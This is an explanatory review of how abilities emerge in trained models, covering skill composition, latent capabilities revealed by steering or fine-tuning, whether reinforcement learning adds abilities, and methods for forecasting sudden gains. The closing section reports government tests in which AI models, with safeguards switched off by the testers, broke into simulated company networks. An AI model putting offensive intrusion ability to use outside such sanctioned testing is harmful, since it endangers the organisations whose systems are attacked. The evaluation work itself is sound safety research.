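Repeating skills in many contexts may smooth out jumps, but it also provides the coverage a network needs to combine those skills. Results from toy models trained on only a few combinations may therefore understate how well language models combine skills. Overlap still does harm if one feature always appears with another, as in Okawa and colleagues' training set, where all the small shapes were triangles.

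Redhardt and colleagues point out that nobody knows the process that generates real data, so researchers can't check whether it meets these conditions. Their main experiments also compare different networks and training sets instead of following one network through training. These experiments support the claim that composition improves with scale but don't show how suddenly it appears.

### What a smooth average can refute

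A smooth average is good evidence against the claim that many abilities arrive together. If most tasks in a benchmark depended on one missing part, or on skills that all joined a giant cluster at the same time, their average score would jump. A steady rise across closely spaced checkpoints would rule out such a simultaneous arrival for those tasks, provided the score could detect it.

The same curve gives almost no evidence about any single ability. If a model suddenly masters one of 300 tasks, the average rises by a third of a percentage point. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically shifts a score near 50 per cent by about 1.6 points. Pretraining loss is even less sensitive. If one token in 100,000 requires a certain skill, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.00005.

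An average also can't show the order in which a model learns skills, because many different orders produce the same curve. It can't be used to test the product rule either, because that requires separate scores for a composite task and each of its components.

To refute the claim that single abilities appear suddenly, researchers would have to measure skills one at a time and find that most improve gradually. The results so far are mixed. Baherwani and colleagues found jumps in Pythia on single prompts. Chan and colleagues found a gradual rise in OLMo-2, but that rise is an average over many pairs of countries.

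## Abilities a model has before prompting reveals them

Nearly all the learning curves so far come from ordinary prompting, so they would miss latent capabilities, which are abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out but some other intervention can. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability, such as better prompts, fine-tuning or changes to its internal activity. If latent capabilities are common, a jump in a test score may only mark the point when ordinary prompting starts to bring out an ability the model already had.

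The best evidence comes from a small image generator. Park and colleagues trained it on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles.

### A sharp turn in concept space

Park and colleagues plot the generator's progress in a concept space, which has one axis for each concept. At every checkpoint, classifiers identify the size and colour of the pictures it produces for a given code. The two results give a point, and the points from successive checkpoints form a path. Small red circles are in one corner and large blue circles in another. The path for small blue circles should end in the corner for small size and blue colour.

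As in *Swing-by Dynamics*, the network learns a concept faster when changing that concept alters the picture more. Park and colleagues call the size of the change in the picture the concept signal.

When size has the stronger signal, the path for small blue circles first heads towards the corner for small red circles. The network gets the size right but gives the circles the colour that small circles had in training. Later, the path turns sharply towards the correct corner. Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve shows when this happens. Park and colleagues reproduce the paths with an equation in which the destination moves from the wrong corner to the correct one, but the equation takes the time of the switch as given, so it doesn't explain the turn.

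### Three ways to ask for a small blue circle

Park and colleagues suspected that the network could already draw small blue circles at the turn, although the ordinary code didn't yet make it do so. They used three methods to test this on checkpoints from five training runs.

The first was plain prompting with the ordinary code. In some runs, it produced small blue circles nearly every time from about step 8,000, but in the others it never worked.

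The second method, overprompting, exaggerates the colour in the code. The code gives a colour as amounts of red, green and blue. If ordinary blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the exaggerated versions go up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The third method changes the network's internal version of the code, h, by adding some of the direction for blue and subtracting some of the direction for large:

h′ = h + αh<sub>blue</sub> − βh<sub>large</sub>

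Both of these methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, close to the turn. Before that, no method worked.

The researchers tried four exaggerated colours as well as the ordinary one, and four values each for α and β. Taking the best of several attempts gives these methods an advantage over a single plain prompt, but they had the same advantage before step 6,000 and still failed, so it can't explain their later success. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the direction for blue also came from the exaggerated colour (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

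Park and colleagues conclude that the network learns in two phases: it suddenly gains the ability, then learns to connect the ordinary code to it. To test this, they took the part of the final network that translates the code and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, plain prompting then worked from about the same point in training as the other two methods. In other runs it didn't, so the two phases do not always take place in separate parts of the network.

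Incomplete descriptions in the training data can lengthen the delay between a model learning an ability and plain prompting revealing it. In a version of the experiment with circles and triangles, the researchers hid the colour in half of the codes for red triangles, then prompted the model for blue triangles. Overprompting worked in every run after about 1,000 training steps, while plain prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

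The gap was largest with photographs of faces from CelebA. A network that had seen men with and without hats, but only bareheaded women, had to produce women with hats. Plain prompting still gave mostly bareheaded women after 2 million training steps, but changing the internal code produced women with hats from about step 500,000. The second phase may therefore never finish, and a researcher who relied on prompts would wrongly conclude that the network can't combine the two concepts.

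### What would count in a language model

Three results together would show that a language model has an ability before prompting reveals it. At some checkpoint, ordinary prompting fails but an intervention too weak to teach the ability succeeds, and at earlier checkpoints the same intervention fails. Without the last result, the intervention might be supplying the ability, or the model might have had it all along. Park and colleagues' experiment with circles meets all three conditions. Their intervention is too weak to teach the task, for example, because choosing the best of 16 combinations of α and β can give the network at most 4 bits of information about it.

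Park and colleagues point to an older example in language models. Several tasks in the BIG-Bench collection seemed too hard for the models of the time until researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. Scores then rose sharply on the harder tasks, known as BIG-Bench Hard. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't teach as training does. But the models combined the steps in writing, so the gains don't show whether they could combine them internally. The models had also finished training when they were tested, so the gains don't show when the ability appeared.

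Similarly, the largest Llama 2 model usually failed to capitalize and swap two words until its prompt included examples of the combined task. This result meets the first two conditions, but again only for a finished model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues come closer, because they tested many checkpoints of OLMo-2 on a puzzle with made-up words. The model could choose the right word from four options better than chance long before it could write the word unaided. A list of four options provides at most 2 bits of information, and it didn't help at earlier checkpoints. However, beating chance is a much lower standard than writing the right word, so part of the delay may be gradual improvement in the ability itself.

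Activation steering is the closest equivalent to Park and colleagues' internal changes. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a language model's internal activity, usually to make a behaviour or topic more prominent. If the vector comes from the same checkpoint and represents only the components of a composite task, such as "Spanish" and "opposite", it can't contain the task's answer. If adding it made an early checkpoint correctly give a word's opposite in Spanish, that would be strong evidence of a latent capability. Most steering experiments use finished models, so they can't show whether steering works earlier in training than prompting does.

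Patching between checkpoints has the opposite problem. Baherwani and colleagues restored most of an ability by copying attention patterns from a later checkpoint into the preceding one, but the later checkpoint already had the ability, so its patterns may have supplied the missing part. The same objection applies to Park and colleagues' swap of the part that translates the code.

### Eliciting and teaching by fine-tuning

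Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it changes the weights. If a model fails a task and then succeeds after training on 100 examples, the training may have drawn out an ability it already had or taught it a new one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that the two cases can start from the same score and propose measuring how much the model learns from the examples.

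Their measure uses the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it. They add up these losses and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>) − n × L<sub>test</sub>

EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models each train on 1,000 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, at a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after 10 questions, so its EDL is 10 × (2 − 0.1), or 19 bits. The second improves at a steady rate over all 1,000 questions, and its EDL is about 950 bits. Although both models have the same scores before and after training, the difference in EDL suggests that training elicited an ability in the first and taught one to the second.

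A model can memorize random labels, but the EDL is close to zero because memorizing them doesn't help the model with new examples. The EDL also separates learning from the number of examples, since a large dataset can contain very little that is new to the model.

A low EDL still doesn't prove that the ability existed before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can greatly narrow down which rule applies, so a few examples may be enough to teach a simple rule. Learning the answer format also causes a rapid early improvement unrelated to the task. Training on the same format with unrelated content controls for this. Another control is to repeat the fine-tuning on much earlier checkpoints. If the same few examples only draw out an existing ability, they should fail there. These checks would also make fine-tuning useful for forecasting.

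By this standard, Zhao and colleagues' Skill-Mix experiment is closer to teaching, because their models needed thousands of texts that combined skills, and single-skill texts in the same format barely helped. The models may still have become better at using something they already had. Repeating the experiment on earlier checkpoints could help test this.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

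Researchers also disagree sharply about this question in reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to improve reasoning. In the usual version, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Some researchers think this only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, while others think it can build new abilities out of old ones.

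Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the first view by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts at a problem therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

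Repeated sampling is one of the cleanest ways to look for a latent capability because it doesn't change the model, so it can't add the capability.

Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models, which lacked this training, overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

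A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, it solves 60 per cent of the problems almost always and the rest never. Its single-attempt score rises from 2 to nearly 60 per cent, but with 128 attempts per problem the base model would solve about 92 per cent of the problems and the trained model only 60 per cent.

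With enough attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but they tested this on only two problems.

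Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the scores at every number of attempts, so comparing these scores can detect an expanded range of abilities. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models better at finding solutions within their existing range but did not extend that range.

### Training on composed functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They suspected that Yue and colleagues had used problems the base models could already solve, which left training little to add. They made a harder task from 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every letter. Each function had a meaningless name, such as "func_16", so a model couldn't guess from the name what the function did.

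The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on single functions until it could apply them by name. They then used reinforcement learning on single functions, on pairs, or on both, and tested the model on combinations of functions that this second stage had left out. The model could write out its reasoning, which makes chaining functions easier.

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model scored about 90 per cent on those functions, but still below 25 per cent on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Multiplying the single-function accuracies would predict 81 per cent on pairs. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy to 64 per cent on pairs, from about 5 per cent to 30 per cent on chains of three, and from 1 per cent to 15 per cent on chains of four.

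More attempts widened the gap on chains of five functions. A model trained on both single functions and pairs led the untrained model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, where the untrained model already did fairly well, the gap shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' results. So both groups may be right about the problems they studied.

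The training on pairs also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target using given numbers. Models that could already do the basics of Countdown improved from about 17 to 35 per cent on three-number puzzles, although their training in combining used only strings. A model without the basics failed completely.

Even this experiment may partly show elicitation. Before the training on pairs, more than half of the model's responses to chains of three functions ignored the chaining. The first stage had trained it on about 116,000 answers about single functions, which may have given it a habit of looking for only one. Reinforcement learning could have broken the habit instead of building a new ability. Telling the model to start with the innermost function and work outwards would be a useful control, because it adds no information about what the functions do.

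Other studies also found that training on separate skills isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often raised models' accuracy above 69 per cent on each, but improved it little on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of problems joined into one raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent in one with 30 billion.

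### When a success is too rare to see

The studies disagree about whether a model needs examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it does. Models already trained on two-part algebra problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models trained only on the separate skills made no progress.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests a reason for the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a solution only if the model sometimes finds it. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three did each operation correctly almost every time. Some then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. The table shows each model's success rate on new combinations, in per cent.

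| Model | Combined examples | Solved within 64 attempts, before RL | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 18 | 6 | 45 |
| | 300 | 89 | 75 | 99 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| | 100 | 63 | 55 | 98 |
| | 300 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 7 | 5 | 31 |
| | 300 | 53 | 19 | 87 |

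Without combined examples, none of the models solved any test problems before reinforcement learning (RL), although the product rule predicts almost perfect scores. RL did not improve two of them. According to its training records, Gemma improved because it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once, given 64 attempts at each.

If the model solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. The test before training used 9,600 attempts, so the most likely result was no successes. A score of zero therefore can't distinguish a missing ability from one that very rarely succeeds, and in this case that difference determined whether reinforcement learning worked.

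Some of Qu's models learned the second operation only as part of combinations. After 300 combined examples, they sometimes used it correctly in a full solution but almost always failed when asked for it alone. In these models, the second operation was the latent capability. A researcher who tested each operation by prompting would have wrongly concluded that the models could solve the combined task without being able to do the second operation.

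### Solutions the base model almost never finds

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided uncertainty about earlier training by pretraining a transformer from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules replace one symbol with several or turn several back into one. The test required the model to reduce a long string to a single symbol in at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded that limit.

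Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. The researchers checked every step and found that the model first got better at single steps, then began merging several steps into one valid shortcut, and later reused the shortcuts it had found.

Reinforcement learning clearly did more here than select complete solutions the model already produced. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, so the model learned a shorter way to reach answers it might have worked out step by step with more tokens.

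Pretraining still determined which shortcuts the model could learn. Shortcuts appeared sooner when the pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row. The model rarely developed them in a control with about as many reductions but fewer in a row. The base model therefore needed training in chaining steps as well as in the steps themselves.

In a similar experiment, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was first fine-tuned to simplify logic circuits one part at a time. It then rarely solved circuits that were too long for this method, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly hard groups of 40, with 16 attempts per circuit. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a type of shortcut that its training had never required. However, Qwen3's pretraining data is unknown and may have included similar simplifications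 in other notation.

### Separate and combined practice

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most systematic comparison of separate and combined practice. Its tasks use data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a program. A single task might be to insert a number into a list. A combined task might be to insert one number, delete another and insert a third, keeping track of the list throughout.

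The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little on combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. Results were similar for OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on tasks that mix insertion and deletion.

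The difference was largest when a task split into branches and the model later had to merge the results. All versions were nearly perfect on single operations, but the one trained only on single operations fell to almost zero on longer combined tasks. Even the version trained on combined tasks did much worse as the problems got longer.

He, Li and colleagues explain this with a limit on how often a model can fail:

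chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C depends on how well the single operations in training match the steps of the combined task. If they match perfectly, C equals the number of steps. A model with a 1 per cent error rate on single operations then fails at most 20 per cent of 20-step tasks, close to the 18 per cent the product rule gives. But if one kind of step is five times as common in combined tasks as in training, C is at least 100, so the limit reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Merging branches may not occur in single-operation training at all, so even perfect scores on single operations don't show whether the model can do it.

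The reverse case, going from combined tasks to single operations, is easier. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the answer, a model that usually succeeds at the whole task must usually get the first step right. Each combined task also contains more operations, so the model trained on combined tasks had more practice at single operations in the same number of training steps.

The study shows which kind of practice helps, but its main comparisons use accuracy rather than success over many attempts, so they can't show whether the base model already solved some combined tasks on rare occasions. The same pattern appeared in a small test of tool use, where models had to make one or several calls to outside functions.

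Models also learn different combinations of skills at different times during reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the structure of solutions to Countdown. Models mastered calculations that split evenly into smaller parts before they mastered long chains in which each step depends on the last. As in toy models, the order depended on how the parts fit together as well as how many there were.

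### Repeating the test on earlier checkpoints

These studies mostly start from finished base models, so they can't show whether an ability was latent earlier in pretraining. Qu describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to intermediate pretraining checkpoints. The reinforcement learning substantially improved reasoning even at relatively early checkpoints, and it could raise scores both when the model had one attempt at a problem and when it had many.

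Reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities, so improvement at an early checkpoint isn't enough to show that the ability was already there. Sampling each checkpoint thousands of times before reinforcement learning would show whether it already produced correct solutions. Giving every checkpoint the same short training on individual skills would show how much of any gain comes from learning the format or practising those skills. If combined tasks then became solvable only from a certain checkpoint onwards, well before ordinary prompting worked, the evidence for a latent ability in a language model would meet the same standard as Park and colleagues' evidence from circles.

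## Forecasting sudden capability gains

The product rule suggests a way to forecast a composite ability before any model has it. A forecaster lists the components, measures a current model's success rate on each, and multiplies the rates. For a future model, the forecaster extrapolates each rate before multiplying. If the components improve before the whole task does, the forecaster can see the ability coming while every model still scores zero on the whole task.

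### A task with 30 steps

Suppose a task has 30 equally hard steps, the model gets one try at each, and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p<sup>30</sup>.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |

If a forecaster measures a model's success rate on each step of a 30-step task as 98 per cent, give or take one percentage point, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 40 to 74 per cent. Narrowing the 95 per cent margin of error to one point takes about 750 trials at that per-step rate.

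The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Model | Mistakes per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.1% |
| Second | 10% | 4% |
| Third | 5% | 21% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 47% |
| Fifth | 1.25% | 69% |

An evaluator who gave each model 20 attempts at the whole task would almost certainly see no successes from the first model, and would have a 42 per cent chance of seeing none from the second. If neither succeeded, the third model would seem to have gained the ability all at once. Measuring the individual steps would show that the error rate had halved from each model to the next.

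### What breaks the estimate

Retries raise the success rate, often by a lot. If a model detects all its mistakes and can redo each step once, its success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 4 to 74 per cent. If it detects only half its mistakes, the whole-task rate is 18 per cent. Repeating the whole task also helps if someone can recognize a good result. With a 4 per cent chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 35 per cent chance of at least one success.

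Correlation between steps can also raise the completion rate above what the product rule predicts. Suppose a model attempts 30-step tasks and averages 98 per cent accuracy per step because it makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten but gets only 80 per cent of the steps right on the tenth. It then completes 90 per cent of the tasks, whereas the product rule predicts 55 per cent.

Interference between steps, by contrast, lowers a model's score on the whole task. In the tests by He, Yang and colleagues, even the strongest models lost more than four percentage points of accuracy per step when they had to switch between skills. If a model's accuracy per step drops from 98 to 94 per cent, its score on the whole task drops from 55 to 16 per cent.

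Forecasts are furthest off when they leave out a component of the task. Suppose a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each of the 30 listed steps, but the task also needs an unlisted component at which it succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. The forecast is 74 per cent, but the true rate is 15 per cent. If the next model gets the unlisted component right 90 per cent of the time, the score jumps to 67 per cent, even though the success rates on the listed steps haven't changed.

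Comparing the forecast with the current model's score on the whole task can reveal such a gap only when the forecast is fairly high. Ten failures in a row would clearly contradict a forecast of 74 per cent, but they are the most likely result if the forecast is 4 per cent.

### Fine-tuning weak models to see ahead

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, avoid the need for a list of components by fine-tuning weak models on the whole task. They describe a model's accuracy by

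accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at B until the loss falls to E, the point of emergence, and then rises at rate A. Fine-tuned models follow the same kind of curve, but their accuracy starts rising at a higher loss, so weaker models can already do the task. Fine-tuning on more examples raised this threshold further.

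They fitted this movement with a second formula, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k (log D)<sup>α</sup> + C

To forecast when ordinary prompting will work, they set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, then checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. To find how early a forecast could be made, they left out the later 3-billion checkpoints and compared the compute used by the best remaining model with that used by the first model to show the ability.

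| Benchmark | What it tests | Lead, as a ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

Every forecast that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints fell well within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. In the tests of how early the method works, any error up to 0.1 counted as a success, which is generous. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, if a 3-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model are both trained on a trillion tokens, their losses differ by about 0.1, and the larger model takes over four times as much compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, was as large as the gap it was supposed to predict across. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that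 succeeded.

Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, the programming exercises in APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved them, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent. Based on fine-tuning results, the researchers forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because Meta never trained a larger LLaMA 2.

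Snell and colleagues contrast this short lead, two to four times the compute, with OpenAI's forecasts across a thousandfold increase, though those forecasts covered abilities that smaller models already showed to some degree. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as agents' tasks do. The toy theories predict the sharpest jumps on such tasks.

### Forecasts across model families

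Most developers train only a handful of models in each family, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore pooled 77 open models from 21 families. Three combined scores captured about 97 per cent of the variation in the models' results on standard benchmarks. The first measured general ability, and the other two emphasized reasoning and programming.

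They then predicted a model's success rate s on a new task from these three scores:

ln( s / (1 − s) ) = β<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>S<sub>3</sub> + α

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When it rises steadily from −3 to 3, the probability of success rises from 5 to 95 per cent, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. With results from only a few models, this smooth curve could easily look like a jump.

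Ruan and colleagues tested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two non-arithmetic tasks, they fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic they used a lower compute cut-off, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The forecasts were accurate, even when the models used to fit the formula did only slightly better than chance.

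"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" also published its formulas in May 2024, before a new generation of open models came out. By September the forecasts had been tested on 20 of these models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they still held. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models.

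The method forecasts one score from others, so it can't predict when a model will reach that score. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. It then uses that rating to predict scores on three agent benchmarks, so any error about the pace of general progress carries over to all three. It makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which differ in how much work goes into the prompts and tools.

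Both methods also need benchmarks that still distinguish between models. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how MMLU stopped doing so. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores could hardly rise any further.

### How often the trends fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks of an earlier study that had reported good predictions from pretraining loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. As the loss fell, performance on the rest got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Only the last of these patterns is a sudden gain, so most of the forecasting failures, which make up 61 per cent of the tasks, need not be dangerous surprises.

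A trend can also depend on seemingly minor choices. To compare models trained on different corpora, researchers must measure the models' loss on some common text. For CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one corpus looked better when that text came from the web and the other when it was computer code. The set-up of the test matters too. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which offered a different number of answer choices and differed in other details.

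Lourie and colleagues think better methods may overcome some of these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of work on small-scale prediction, reports that the link Du and colleagues found between pretraining loss and ability also holds across architectures and tokenizers, as long as the models were trained on the same data. Developers who change their data with each generation therefore can't rely on this link to forecast what their next model will be able to do.

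### Forecasting a probability

All these methods predict a single curve, but two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs both the chance that a run gains the ability and the score of a run that does. The average score over all runs may be one that no single run would get.

Average accuracy across training runs can give a misleading picture of how performance changes with model size. In small transformers trained to count, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse. Some of the irregular trends that Lourie and colleagues found might have the same cause.

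A few training runs give only a rough estimate of the chance that a model will gain an ability. If none of ten small models has the ability, the chance that the next one of the same kind gains it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Baherwani and colleagues had ten runs at each size, but a developer of a leading model usually has one. The number of developers also matters to a regulator. If five companies each train a model with an independent 20 per cent chance of gaining an ability, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the models will gain it.

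In small models, examining a network's internals can make it less uncertain when a single run will gain an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 transformers that differed only in their seeds. A formula based only on batch size and sequence length gives the same prediction for all of them. Howe recorded when each network formed a previous-token head, which induction heads rely on. The timing of this step predicted the order in which the networks gained induction almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training.

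Howe also tried to make the method fail by using networks that could not learn induction and an artificial language in which a previous-token head is useful on its own. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule that required more of the mechanism to be in place gave none. So a precursor is a reliable warning only if researchers understand how the ability works, and nobody has that understanding of abilities such as running a long project.

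### Compute, loss and the calendar

A forecast also needs a variable to extrapolate against. Many people use training compute because outsiders can estimate it and governments can limit it. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, and that outside estimates have usually been too high.

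If algorithms improve, the same compute produces a stronger model each year. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. A curve relating ability to compute would then be out of date before anyone could use it. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that such progress undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

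Pretraining loss is a better guide because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as size. Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that comes later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

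The rate at which loss falls also changes over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same private code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one. Even a forecaster who knew exactly which loss an ability required could have predicted its arrival years too late by assuming the old rate would continue.

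People disagree about why the pace changed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast pace may not last.

General measures of ability have had similar breaks in trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the labs sped up at different times, with OpenAI's models starting to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Progress was close to linear between these breaks, so straight-line forecasts would have worked well for long periods but failed at the breaks, when a warning was most valuable.

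### A network that no model had beaten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest network, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

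With so few runs, the true change may be smaller than a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate at 78 per cent or higher, at 95 per cent confidence. If Sol also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true rate could have been up to 22 per cent. On a task with 30 equal steps, success on each step would only have to rise from about 95.1 to 99.2 per cent to lift the overall rate from 22 to 78 per cent. That is still about a sixfold drop in errors per step, so the compounding of errors across steps explains only part of the jump.

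Scores on an easier network had given some warning. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. It also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks in one set. No model could do any of them before April 2025.

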